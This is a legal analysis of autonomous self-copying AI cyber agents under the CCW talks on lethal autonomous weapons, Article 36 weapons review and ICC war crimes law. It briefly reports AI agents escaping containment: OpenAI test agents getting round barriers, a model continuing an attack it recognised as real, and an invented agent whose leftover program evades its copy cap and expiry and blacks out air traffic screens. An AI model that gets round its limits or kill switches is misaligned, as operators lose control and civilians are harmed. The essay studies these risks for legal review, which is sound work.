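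A drone that dives into enemy radars is a LAWS, because the explosion could kill the people operating them. Somewhat oddly, a program that switches off the same radars, and selects them just as autonomously, probably isn't one, because switching off a radar does not itself kill anyone. Aircraft might then bomb the undefended site, but most people would say the bombs caused any deaths.

An agent that can cut off a city's electricity is harder to classify, since patients who depend on electrical equipment could die. The main description does not specify how direct the link between the strike and the death must be. Denmark and the United States might include such an agent because they count foreseeable indirect effects when they assess cyber operations, while Israel might exclude it because it wants a closer causal link.

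| System | Does it select its targets? | Could striking them kill? | Is it a LAWS under paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts radars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radar program from the opening case | Yes, within a category | Not directly | Probably not |
| AI agent able to cut off a city's power | Yes | Yes, if indirect deaths count | Arguable |
| NotPetya | Doubtful | Only indirectly | Probably not |
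| AI agent able only to copy data | Yes | No | No |

### Has any government said whether software counts?

No CCW state seems to have said publicly whether the description covers purely digital systems. Indirect evidence suggests most delegations were thinking of physical weapons. The guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 mention cybersecurity only as protection against people hacking a weapon or feeding it false data. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research wrote scenarios to help delegates apply IHL to LAWS, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their settings as air, land and sea. But the scenarios were practical exercises, so their omission of cyberspace does not settle what paragraph 25 means.

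The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions explicitly exclude autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so an American cyber agent needs no senior review under the directive. The military's separate rules on legal review can still apply.

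The exclusion may not last, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency based on reporting by *The Washington Post*. So the exclusion was presumably still in force then.

The directive sets out which officials must approve what, and is not a legal opinion that a cyber tool can never be an autonomous weapon. But it makes it likely that American negotiators read "weapon" in the Geneva text as something physical. They could make this reading explicit, because the December draft left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, and Türkiye's closing statement indicates that the description is still open to future understandings.

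### What the text would prohibit

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, which the group revised before adopting its report, has the fullest wording of the prohibitions. One provision prohibits, in all circumstances, the use of LAWS that are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". For indiscriminate weapons, this repeats the existing ban. The text does not define "inherently indiscriminate", so states could still disagree about whether one realistic lawful use is enough to keep a weapon outside the ban. The words "incapable of being used", which also appear in the US Law of War Manual, better fit the permissive reading that one such use is enough.

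Another provision prohibits using LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The prohibition covers unlawful uses of lawful weapons as well as unlawful weapons.

The word "anticipated" adds to the effects test in Additional Protocol I, which mentions only limiting effects. But users need to anticipate effects only "as required by IHL", so an unpredictable agent confined to a closed network of military radars could still comply. The provision also covers only effects "in attack", so a worm that copies itself harmlessly onto civilian computers would not break it, at least in the view of states that do not regard such copying as an attack.

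The ICRC called this second prohibition essential in its August 2026 working paper on the July draft. It paired the prohibition with a paragraph requiring LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its view, the two paragraphs together put the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks into practice. They expressed the ICRC's argument about black-box weapons in treaty-like form. If states had accepted it, the case against unpredictable agents would have been much stronger.

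They did not accept it. The final report has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. A lawyer can therefore cite it as evidence that states apply the general ban to autonomous weapons, but not as evidence that they consider a weapon indiscriminate just because it is unpredictable.

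### Limits on changing, stopping and spreading

The December text also lists measures that states "should" take to keep LAWS under human judgement and control. The most important one for adaptive systems is to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would rule out an agent that can switch its target from radars to a power station on its own.

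The measure seems to have been dropped in the last hours of the talks. On the evening of 4 September, Türkiye was still recording how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. About a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, France listed limits on changes to those parameters and legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Both omissions matter most for weapons that adapt after launch.

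Under the December text, states should make sure that they can deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a worm that nobody can recall could still satisfy the measure by deleting itself on a set date. France did not include deactivation in its list of missing elements, which is weak evidence that some version of the measure survived.

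The December text does not cover self-copying. Its limits on scale apply to the types of targets, duration, geographical area and number of engagements. A worm that makes a million copies of itself and then disables one radar has carried out one engagement. The limit on area would help only if the operators could keep the worm inside a particular network, because a program can leave a country without anyone moving it.

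The group also removed a paragraph that, in the December text, said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. This would have gone further than the customary ban, which covers only use. The chair explained the removal on 3 September, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implies treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

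### Who cut the text, and why?

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the late changes. Xinhua and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a more detailed account from *The Washington Post*. According to that account, the two countries used a closed meeting on the last day, without cameras or civil society observers, to push through changes that, among other deletions, removed a requirement for humans to review targets an AI system had identified. Each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. The deletions it described largely match the list from Human Rights Watch.

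The United States had given a legal reason the day before. Its delegate said the text should state existing law accurately and make clear where it was describing something else, since the states in the room had joined different treaties. This argument has some merit, because IHL sets no standard of predictability, and the chair himself acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed language under IHL. It is less convincing for measures that the text introduced with "should", because the text did not present these as existing law.

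### What governments want

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States was more positive about the work. It praised the new description and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified system. It did not say at that meeting whether the result should be binding, but at the Review Conference in November it preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

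China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether it wanted a treaty. India called the elements a strong foundation and wanted the group to keep deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and setting up parallel processes.

Türkiye put the most detailed reservations on record. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations, that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that accepting the text does not mean accepting its paragraphs as customary law. Its examples included paragraph 32, which in the July draft prohibited effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the effects test could bind it mainly through customary law. The statement does not reject the test, but it makes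 the Geneva text weak evidence that Türkiye accepts the test.

The United Kingdom welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty at the preparatory meeting. France was willing to negotiate an instrument and would settle for less if consensus required it. Germany and France have for several years jointly proposed a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. They also submitted a paper with Belgium and Singapore before the Review Conference.

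Many other states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Austria said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, and South Africa and Switzerland took similar positions. Panama said that the elements could not be interpreted in a way that conflicted with existing law, especially the prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.

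The ICRC also wanted negotiations, and asked for the July draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. If that restriction applied to software, an agent could attack radar controllers but not a civilian power station that also supplies an army base. This would rule out many of the most dangerous targets for a cyber agent. However, the paper does not mention cyber operations, and the ICRC has made no similar proposal for them.

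In these statements, the governments argued mostly about whether the rules should be binding and how strict they should be. None of them asked the group to cover cyber systems.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ending a day late. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations in one year. But the conference decides by consensus, so majority support was not enough to adopt the proposal.

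Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. By about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer guaranteed a binding treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase had been removed. Løvold strongly favours a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with JURIST's. The expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

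The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported growing support midway through the conference. The rise from 76 to 98 states may partly reflect a looser count, because JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations.

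The week's argument over whether to restate existing law or develop new rules could affect software more than the argument over "negotiate". Under some drafts, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary. Such an instrument would probably leave the law on self-spreading code as it is, since no existing rule covers it specifically. A mandate to develop new rules would at least let a state propose one on code that copies itself.

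### Do agents fall between two forums?

States discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW and cyber operations mainly in the UN's Global Mechanism. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the autonomous weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI. They also seem to be missing an opportunity to align them with discussions of cyber operations. The CCW group has worked in detail on weapons that act on their own and, until its last night, on weapons that adapt, but it has had little reason to consider weapons that copy themselves. The Global Mechanism deals with digital technology, but it is only beginning to consider tools that act with little human direction.

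A self-copying AI agent could therefore be partly relevant to both forums without being fully covered by either. Suppose a state releases one to disable an enemy's air defences. If another state complains in the CCW, the first can reply that the agent is not lethal and therefore not a LAWS. If the other state complains in the Global Mechanism instead, it can cite no agreed text on how much freedom an agent may have to choose targets or change its methods.

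This gap is only in the detailed rules. The general ban on indiscriminate weapons applies whether or not a weapon is a LAWS, so in wartime the agent would still have to pass the aiming and effects tests. The December text also keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of customary law, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no agreement covers. This guards against the argument that whatever the text leaves out is permitted.

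But general rules leave much more room for argument. A state with an agent that can rewrite its own limits could accept the ban and claim that its weapon complies, and there would be no agreed standard for testing, human control or the number of copies the agent may make. Both forums work by consensus, so a few states could also stop either one from setting such standards.

Starting in the CCW would be easier than creating a third forum. India, Russia, South Africa and South Korea would probably oppose a new forum, since all four have warned against moving or splitting the talks on autonomous weapons. Within the CCW, states could record an understanding that "weapons" includes destructive code, or that "loss of life" includes deaths caused indirectly by disabling essential services. The United States has suggested subgroups on particular legal and technical issues for the next two years,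 and one of these could take up software if a state asked.

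## Can built-in limits and legal review make such a system lawful?

States have not agreed on how to test a weapon that copies itself or rewrites its own plans, so each state has to judge its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the treaty's parties to review every new weapon. The outcome may depend on built-in limits, such as an expiry date or a check on which machine the program has reached.

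### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a new weapon, means or method of warfare applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts it, so lawyers should start while engineers can still change the design. Tattersall and Copeland explain in *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a chapter in a 2021 CCDCOE book, that an old weapon needs another review if the state substantially modifies it or takes on treaty obligations that could change the result.

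Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and no outside body checks the result. Each state also decides what counts as a weapon, and it has no legal duty to review a cyber tool that falls outside its own definition.

The position of states outside the protocol is less clear. Tattersall and Copeland find that few people claim Article 36 as a whole is customary law, but some academics and courts support a narrower duty to check new means of warfare against the customary bans, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Schmitt (2019), in *Wired warfare 3.0*, says that even states outside the protocol recognise the need to ensure that new cyber weapons comply with IHL. He cites only a US military manual and a US Air Force instruction, which are weak evidence of what states other than the United States accept.

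### How many states review cyber weapons?

Few states are known to review any weapons. Tattersall and Copeland name 14 that have publicly acknowledged doing so, and four more (China, Russia, Japan and South Korea) that have said so in the Geneva talks. All but Israel are parties to the protocol, and these 17 make up about a tenth of its parties. SIPRI (2017) also found that only "a very limited number of states" had a formal procedure.

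Even fewer have said that they review cyber tools. Tattersall and Copeland identify only the United Kingdom and Australia among the parties, and only the United States outside the treaty. SIPRI has described who conducts reviews in nine states and by what method, based on the governments' answers to a questionnaire, but not what the reviewers decided about particular weapons. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. States may well have done so in secret, since an enemy could learn from a published review what to look for.

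Australia held expert meetings on how to review autonomous weapons and submitted a paper about them to the Geneva group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

### Six limits and how they can fail

*Avoiding civilian harm from military cyber operations during armed conflicts* (ICRC, 2021) presents the findings of a January 2020 ICRC expert meeting on how to reduce the harm that military cyber operations do to civilians. Mačák and Lawson's summary, *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations* (2021), describes three technical limits: "system-fencing", "geo-fencing" and kill switches. It treats expiry dates as a type of kill switch, though they work differently from a remote stop signal. Engineers can also cap the number of copies or require a human to approve each strike.

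System-fencing means malware runs only if the machine it reaches precisely matches the target, as Stuxnet's sabotage code did. This mainly addresses the aiming test, but it also helps with the effects test because copies that end up elsewhere do no damage. In a fixed worm, the check can fail if its description of the target also fits somebody else's equipment. Even if the check identifies the right machine, the worm can still harm civilians, for example if one server handles both an army's supply orders and a hospital's pharmacy.

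If an agent's AI model decides whether a machine matches the intended target, it could explain away evidence that it has the wrong machine. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar when it noted that the company it was attacking was real and continued the attack. Engineers can leave the decision to separate, fixed code instead, but that code may guard only the purpose-built destructive component. The agent can still do a lot of damage with the ordinary commands administrators use to delete files and stop services.

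Geo-fencing confines malware to a range of internet addresses, which addresses the effects test by limiting how far the effects reach. It does little to help aim the malware at military targets, since most computers in any country's address range are civilian. Addresses also correspond only roughly to places. A network with no internet connection is a much better boundary, although people can still carry a fixed worm out of it on a laptop or USB stick.

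Containing an agent depends heavily on who controls the boundary. The Toronto researchers put their worm's containment where the worm could not change it. A state attacking an enemy's network cannot do the same, because the enemy owns the equipment and may connect it to something else at any time. The boundary then exists only in the agent's own code and instructions. OpenAI's test agents got around barriers even on systems that OpenAI controlled.

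A cap on copies limits the scale of the effects only if it applies to the total. If each copy may make at most three more, one original can still grow to 88,573 copies after ten generations (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰). If the program also stops copying after five generations, the total cannot exceed 364, which gives the lawyer an upper limit even when each copy produces more than one new copy on average. In a worm whose code does not change, the cap fails if the code contains a mistake or someone releases the worm more often than planned. An agent that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm did, could lose the cap. An agent can also harm many machines without copying itself to any of them.

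Expiry dates limit how long the effects last. A worm with fixed code may fail to stop on time if the host computer's clock is wrong, and an expiry date doesn't limit the damage done before it. WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their harm within days, so a one-month expiry would hardly have reduced it. An agent may also leave behind new accounts, changed settings or small programs that have no expiry date. Tattersall and Copeland compare leftover code to unexploded munitions and suggest that a state might review it for that reason.

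Kill switches address the effects test most directly, because operators can use them after something has gone wrong. In Scenario 10, a working kill switch strengthened the case for the malware but wasn't essential to it. But the stop signal has to reach every copy. If a fixed worm has infected 100,000 computers and 1 percent of them are offline when the operators send the signal, 1,000 copies remain and may start spreading again. Someone must also notice the problem and decide to act, which took OpenAI weeks. Switching off the state's servers would stop an agent that relies on them, but an agent that carries its own model may have changed the part of its code that checks for a stop signal.

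Human approval is one way to meet the aiming test, since a person confirms each target before the strike. Mačák and Lawson say commanders or operators of autonomous cyber systems should always keep enough control to make "context-specific judgements" under IHL. A fixed worm on a network without an outside connection cannot send a request for approval. Where it can, there may be too many requests to review properly. At five minutes each, 1,000 requests would take one person 83 hours, and a tired officer may start approving them unread. With an agent, the officer may see only the agent's own summary of its findings. The agent may also do harm before it requests approval, for example by disabling a civilian machine on the way to the target.

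Several limits are safer than one, but only if they fail independently. If two limits each fail once in 100 operations and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same operation about once in 10,000. If both are stored in a file that the agent can edit, a single change may remove them, and the rate at which both fail could be close to one in 100. A lawyer reviewing an adaptive agent should therefore ask where each limit is stored, what can alter it and whether it still works when the others have failed.

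Limits in the code also carry more legal weight than limits in a commander's orders. Coded limits are part of the weapon's design, so they apply in every normal use. Orders only restrict how people use the weapon, so the reviewer needs some reason to believe people will follow them.

### A fictional agent under review

In this invented example, a state that is party to the protocol wants an agent to keep an enemy's air-defence radars offline for 48 hours. Small programs copy themselves through the military network that links the radars. They send what they find to an AI model on the state's servers, which sends back instructions. Fixed code allows at most 200 copies, deletes each one after 48 hours and shuts down any copy that loses contact with the servers for ten minutes. The military network's only outside link is to a civilian air traffic centre.

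The lawyer first has to establish that a review is necessary. This state counts loss of function, so the review goes ahead. A state that counts only physical damage could decide there is nothing to review.

Tattersall and Copeland propose a review in nine parts, beginning with the weapon's design and its normal or expected use. For this agent, the lawyer would ask for:

- a description of how it spreads, what does the harm and which decisions the AI model makes
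- the exact version of the model, and the data used to train and test it
- a recent map of the target network, including every civilian service that relies on it
- the operators' orders and training, as evidence of how they will really use it
- records of every test, including the failed ones

Reviewers of ordinary weapons presume that soldiers will use them lawfully and examine only the weapon itself. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds when software carries out part of the targeting, and that the reviewer must then also test whether the software can follow the targeting rules. They propose five steps for this test, and an agent that fails any step goes back to the engineers.

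| Step | What the testers do | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Check the limits and whether the agent can edit them | Passes after one correction |
| Isolated device | Run the agent on a copy of the radar controller and on similar civilian models | No wrong strikes in 500 runs |
| Simulated network | Add the other computers, the air traffic centre and random faults | Six serious failures in 300 runs |
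| Network with physical equipment | Connect real radar hardware to the simulation | Not reached |
| Live environment | Try parts of the agent on real networks, without the harmful part | Not reached |

In the six failures, the agent had written a short program that switched the radars off again whenever someone restarted them, and had installed it on a machine that the air traffic centre also used. When the testers cut the link to the servers, the agent's copies shut down after ten minutes, as designed. The short program was not a copy of the agent, so the cap and the expiry date did not apply to it and it kept running. The air traffic controllers' screens stayed dark until the testers ended the run.

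The agent failed in six of 300 runs, or 2 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. These failures would justify refusal because the harm has no end date, falls on civilians and could cause a plane crash. The military might accept the same rate if the agent were only failing to disable a radar. The state also now knows that the agent can get around all of its limits at once, so it could not honestly say that it can limit the agent's effects in the planned use.

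The state might have missed this if it had defined the review more narrowly. Tattersall and Copeland describe several ways to set a review's scope, including one that examines only the parts of a cyber weapon that directly enable combat functions and leaves out how the weapon gets in and spreads. Reviewers who did that here might have stopped after the second step, where the agent performed perfectly.

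After a refusal, engineers could remove the agent's ability to install programs that run without it and block its access to any machine that the air traffic centre uses. The tests would then start again from the first step. If the agent completed 3,000 simulated runs without a serious failure and passed the last two steps, the lawyer might approve it for this one network, provided the map is no more than a few days old. That approval would not cover use on the internet.

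### When does an approval run out?

The approval covers only the version the testers examined. A new AI model could change the agent's behaviour completely, even if the rest of the code stayed the same. Palisade's results for successive Claude models show how large such a change can be. If engineers replaced the model on the servers on the second day of the operation, they would be using a weapon that nobody had reviewed.

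A different target may also require a new review, as may a tool that gives the agent a new ability. Changing the limits themselves would require one too, for example if a commander wanted 2,000 copies instead of 200. Trivial changes would not. Cases in between are harder to judge, and Tattersall and Copeland say it is unclear how the duty to review a weapon again works in practice.

Legal review is most difficult when an agent keeps learning after launch. If the agent learns which of two tested commands switches off a radar faster, the original test results still apply. If it learns a new way into other machines, the state would need to stop it and review it again, which is possible only if the agent reports the change and still responds to its kill switch. Restricting the agent to tested methods would be safer, but would remove much of the advantage of using an agent.

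### Is a rigorous review enough?

Eric Talbot Jensen argues that the general standard of weapons review remains sufficient for autonomous systems, including cyber ones, because states have not agreed on how much human control the law requires. But he says someone must keep collecting data and checking compliance as the system learns. Tattersall and Copeland, writing in the same book, are also fairly optimistic. They think reviewers can assess an agent without knowing exactly how it will do its damage, as long as its effects are predictable or limits can contain them.

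This argument works well for an isolated network that the state has mapped accurately, because engineers can build a realistic copy and run the agent in it thousands of times. Nobody can build a realistic copy of the internet, because it contains billions of devices, many of them old or badly configured, and changes every day. Testing the agent on the real internet could cause the spread that the reviewers are worried about.

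Jensen's condition is also hard to meet for cyber weapons. Tattersall and Copeland point out that a tool built for one operation is unlikely to send back data when it has finished, so the data must come from testing and training. A system that rewrites its plan during the operation may therefore behave in new ways without its reviewers finding out.

Some engineers want to build the legal checks into the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design that blocks any engagement outside the mission plan and records who authorised each one. According to the paper, such a system would still need an Article 36 review. A mission plan can contain mistakes, and the component that enforces it needs testing like any other.

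Nayak and colleagues propose a numerical standard with a pass mark. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, how well the state can predict, stop and later audit it, and how much time the state has to intervene. The ability to stop it has the largest weight, 30 percent. Stuxnet scores 0.44 overall and only 0.29 on stopping. They call the weights and scores illustrative, and no court has adopted the pass mark. They also require a separate check on each part, because good records may partly make up for a missing kill switch in the average. The method is probably more useful as a checklist than as a test of lawfulness.

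Tattersall and Copeland are optimistic about legal review, but they say that if reviewers cannot properly analyse some or all of a weapon's expected uses, the state will probably have to limit or prohibit its use. A careful reviewer should therefore refuse to approve a self-copying agent that can rewrite its own limits and is meant for the open internet. Jensen could reply that such a refusal shows review working as it should. But the reviewer usually works for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely learn what the review contained.

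Nayak and colleagues would require every review panel to include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in IHL. They would also require the state to deposit the review's findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use. Most governments would probably refuse to hand over findings about a secret weapon. Adding an outside expert with a security clearance would be much easier, and a state could do it without waiting for a treaty.

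## What other law applies if the weapon itself is not banned?

A state whose worm passes its weapons review must still obey the bans on indiscriminate attacks and excessive civilian harm each time it releases the worm. It also has a duty of precaution, and breaching it can make a release unlawful even when the expected harm is small.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that their targets are military, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If an agent inside an enemy base could disable a radar controller just as well with a program that cannot copy itself, the attacker should probably not use a worm.

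Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive. The users of a worm can do this only if they have built in a way to stop it. Article 57 doesn't mention kill switches, and a state might have a good reason to leave one out, since an enemy who discovered the stop signal could use it too. A state that left one out without such a reason would have trouble showing that it took all feasible precautions.

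### A worm that reaches a neutral country

CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a worked example by Jonathan Horowitz and Florentina Pircher, deals with harm outside the countries at war. State A is fighting State B and wants to disable the command system that coordinates B's forces. Its operators write a worm that damages the system's consoles beyond repair. They know some civilian consoles share the flaw it exploits, so they add a check meant to keep the worm from activating on them. They still see a moderate likelihood that it will spread to civilian consoles and activate. It would then ruin one console at a university in State B and a large number at universities in neutral State C.

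Lawyers disagree about whether State A must count the harm in State C when it assesses proportionality. Some say only the harm in State B counts, because most IHL rules traditionally apply only in the territory of the states at war. This is partly meant to protect neutral countries. The proportionality rule permits some civilian harm, and they do not want it to permit harm in a country that is not fighting. Others say all foreseeable harm counts, wherever it occurs. CCDCOE finds more support for the second view, partly because the states that negotiated Additional Protocol I rejected several attempts to exclude harm far from the target.

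Suppose there are 2,000 vulnerable consoles in State C and the chance of escape is 30 percent. If only harm in State B counts, State A expects to ruin 0.3 civilian consoles. If all harm counts, it expects to ruin about 600. That average is misleading because the worm will ruin either no civilian consoles or about 2,000. A careful commander should therefore also consider whether ruining 2,000 would be acceptable.

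Even when all the harm is counted, CCDCOE thinks it would probably not be excessive, because the command system is critical to State B's operations. But the attack would probably break the law of neutrality, a separate set of rules protecting countries that stay out of a war between states, because the harm in State C is foreseeable, more than trivial, and intrusive. State A may therefore be allowed to ruin a university's console in State B but not in a neutral country.

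The scenario helps show how to count harm, but it is weak evidence that such a worm is lawful overall, because it assumes that the attack is not indiscriminate and that the built-in check is a sufficient precaution. Both assumptions are doubtful when the operators think the check is moderately likely to fail.

### The war crime with no list

A state that breaks these rules owes reparation, but its breach does not by itself make any individual guilty of a crime. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* lists war crimes in Article 8, and clause (2)(b)(xx) covers using "inherently indiscriminate" weapons and methods in wars between states. The clause applies only if the weapon is subject to "a comprehensive prohibition" and states have added it to an annex. States have never adopted an annex, so the Court cannot convict anyone under the clause.

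A legal blog post, *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* (2010), calls the clause an "empty shell", mainly because of the dispute over nuclear weapons. A general ban on indiscriminate weapons might have covered them, and some states would not accept that. At the 1998 Rome conference, Jordan's delegate said he would find it hard to explain why expanding bullets were prohibited but nuclear weapons were not. Belgium later proposed an annex, replaced it with separate amendments, and dropped those on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines for lack of support.

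In 2017 states did add blinding lasers, biological weapons and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, each as a separate crime. Even then, some delegations doubted the need to add new weapons, according to a report of the ICC Assembly of States Parties. An amendment on mines stayed on the agenda.

Self-spreading code is much further from qualifying for the list than mines are, because no treaty comprehensively prohibits it. An amendment would also apply only to the parties that accept it. But the missing annex does not make any weapon lawful, because under Article 10 the Statute's list of crimes does not limit other rules of international law.

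### Which other war crimes could fit?

In March 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor published its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* for public comment. The draft gives the example of "a destructive, proliferating worm" that can seriously and indiscriminately harm many kinds of computer. The prosecutor thinks intentionally using such a worm may amount to the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

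The Statute does not make an indiscriminate attack a crime in itself. The argument relies on earlier judgments of the Court, in which judges accepted that such an attack can count as an attack on civilians if the harm to them is so great that the attacker appears to have intended it. The judges also treated the use of a weapon with indiscriminate effects as relevant evidence. A weapon's indiscriminate nature can therefore help prove a different crime, even though clause (xx) has no effect.

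The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutor issued the final policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* reports that the policy's examples include cyber activities with indiscriminate effects in armed conflict. The policy explains what the prosecutor might charge and does not bind the judges. No publicly known ICC cases focus on cyber-enabled crimes.

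The prosecutor has also avoided some of the disputes that matter most for worms. In the draft policy, the prosecutor takes no position on whether an operation that only stops computers from working is an attack. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) reports that the final policy leaves open whether data alone is an object. The prosecutor does consider an operation an attack if it could lead to death, injury or damage.

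Destroying the enemy's property without military necessity is another possible charge. The charge does not depend on the definition of an attack, and data can be "property" under the draft. This might be the simplest charge for a worm that wipes files.

| War crime under the Rome Statute | Main difficulty when the weapon is a worm |
|---|---|
| Directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects | The accused may really have been aiming at a military target |
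| Launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm | The accused must have known that it would |
| Destroying the enemy's property without military necessity | Does not cover property in neutral countries |
| Using an inherently indiscriminate weapon | No annex |

### What the accused must have known

The Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Article 30 says a person knows about a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who releases a worm with a one-in-three chance of escaping and wiping civilian computers does not know that it will escape, so the Court would probably not convict. Customary law may be stricter. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a 2006 ruling by the Yugoslavia tribunal that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a national court applying customary law might convict.

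If an agent spreads to enough machines, even a small risk of error on each one can make a wrong strike almost certain. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong strike on each machine it reaches, and the errors are independent. If it reaches ten machines, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 1 percent. If it reaches 10,000, the chance of no wrong strikes is only about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). A commander who had seen test results showing this error rate could hardly deny knowing that the agent would harm some civilian objects. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

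Unpredictable AI makes it much harder to prove what an operator knew. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe an operator who has little time to approve a list of military networks that an AI system has identified. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of attacking civilian objects, because the operator neither intended nor foresaw it. Wilmshurst and colleagues also question whether harm that an AI system starts by itself is legally an "attack" at all.

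Unpredictability can therefore strengthen the case against a weapon while weakening the case against the person who used it. In the draft policy, the prosecutor said only that the usual rules on intent apply to autonomous AI. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the Court, commented that the draft did not sufficiently address opaque or semi-autonomous systems. Prosecutors cannot charge the AI or the company that built it, because the Court tries only human beings. The final policy makes clear that company officers and employees can face charges, according to the extracts in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025).

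The Court can normally try a crime only if it happened in a country that accepts its jurisdiction or the accused is a national of one. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to its statute. Ukraine has accepted jurisdiction over events from February 2014 onward, so the Court could in principle examine NotPetya. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a 2024 Reuters report that the prosecutor was investigating cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes.

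National courts may have more options. Parties to Additional Protocol I must prosecute anyone who wilfully launches an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, but only if the attack kills or seriously injures someone. Some countries go further, including Ecuador, whose criminal code has broader provisions on weapons that are incompatible with IHL.

### Rules outside armed conflict

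War crimes require an armed conflict, and most cyber incidents happen outside one. Other rules then govern what states may do to each other, and states disagree about these rules at least as much as about attacks.

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory, including the computers there. France, Germany and many other states hold that a foreign state's cyber operation can violate sovereignty. The United Kingdom does not accept that there is a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Those who accept such a rule disagree about how much interference breaks it. The Tallinn experts agreed that physical damage breaks it but could not agree on intrusions with milder effects, whereas the African Union's common position treats any unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful.

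In the African Union's view, a state breaks the law in peacetime if its worm merely copies itself onto another country's computers. But spreading alone would not make the worm an indiscriminate weapon.

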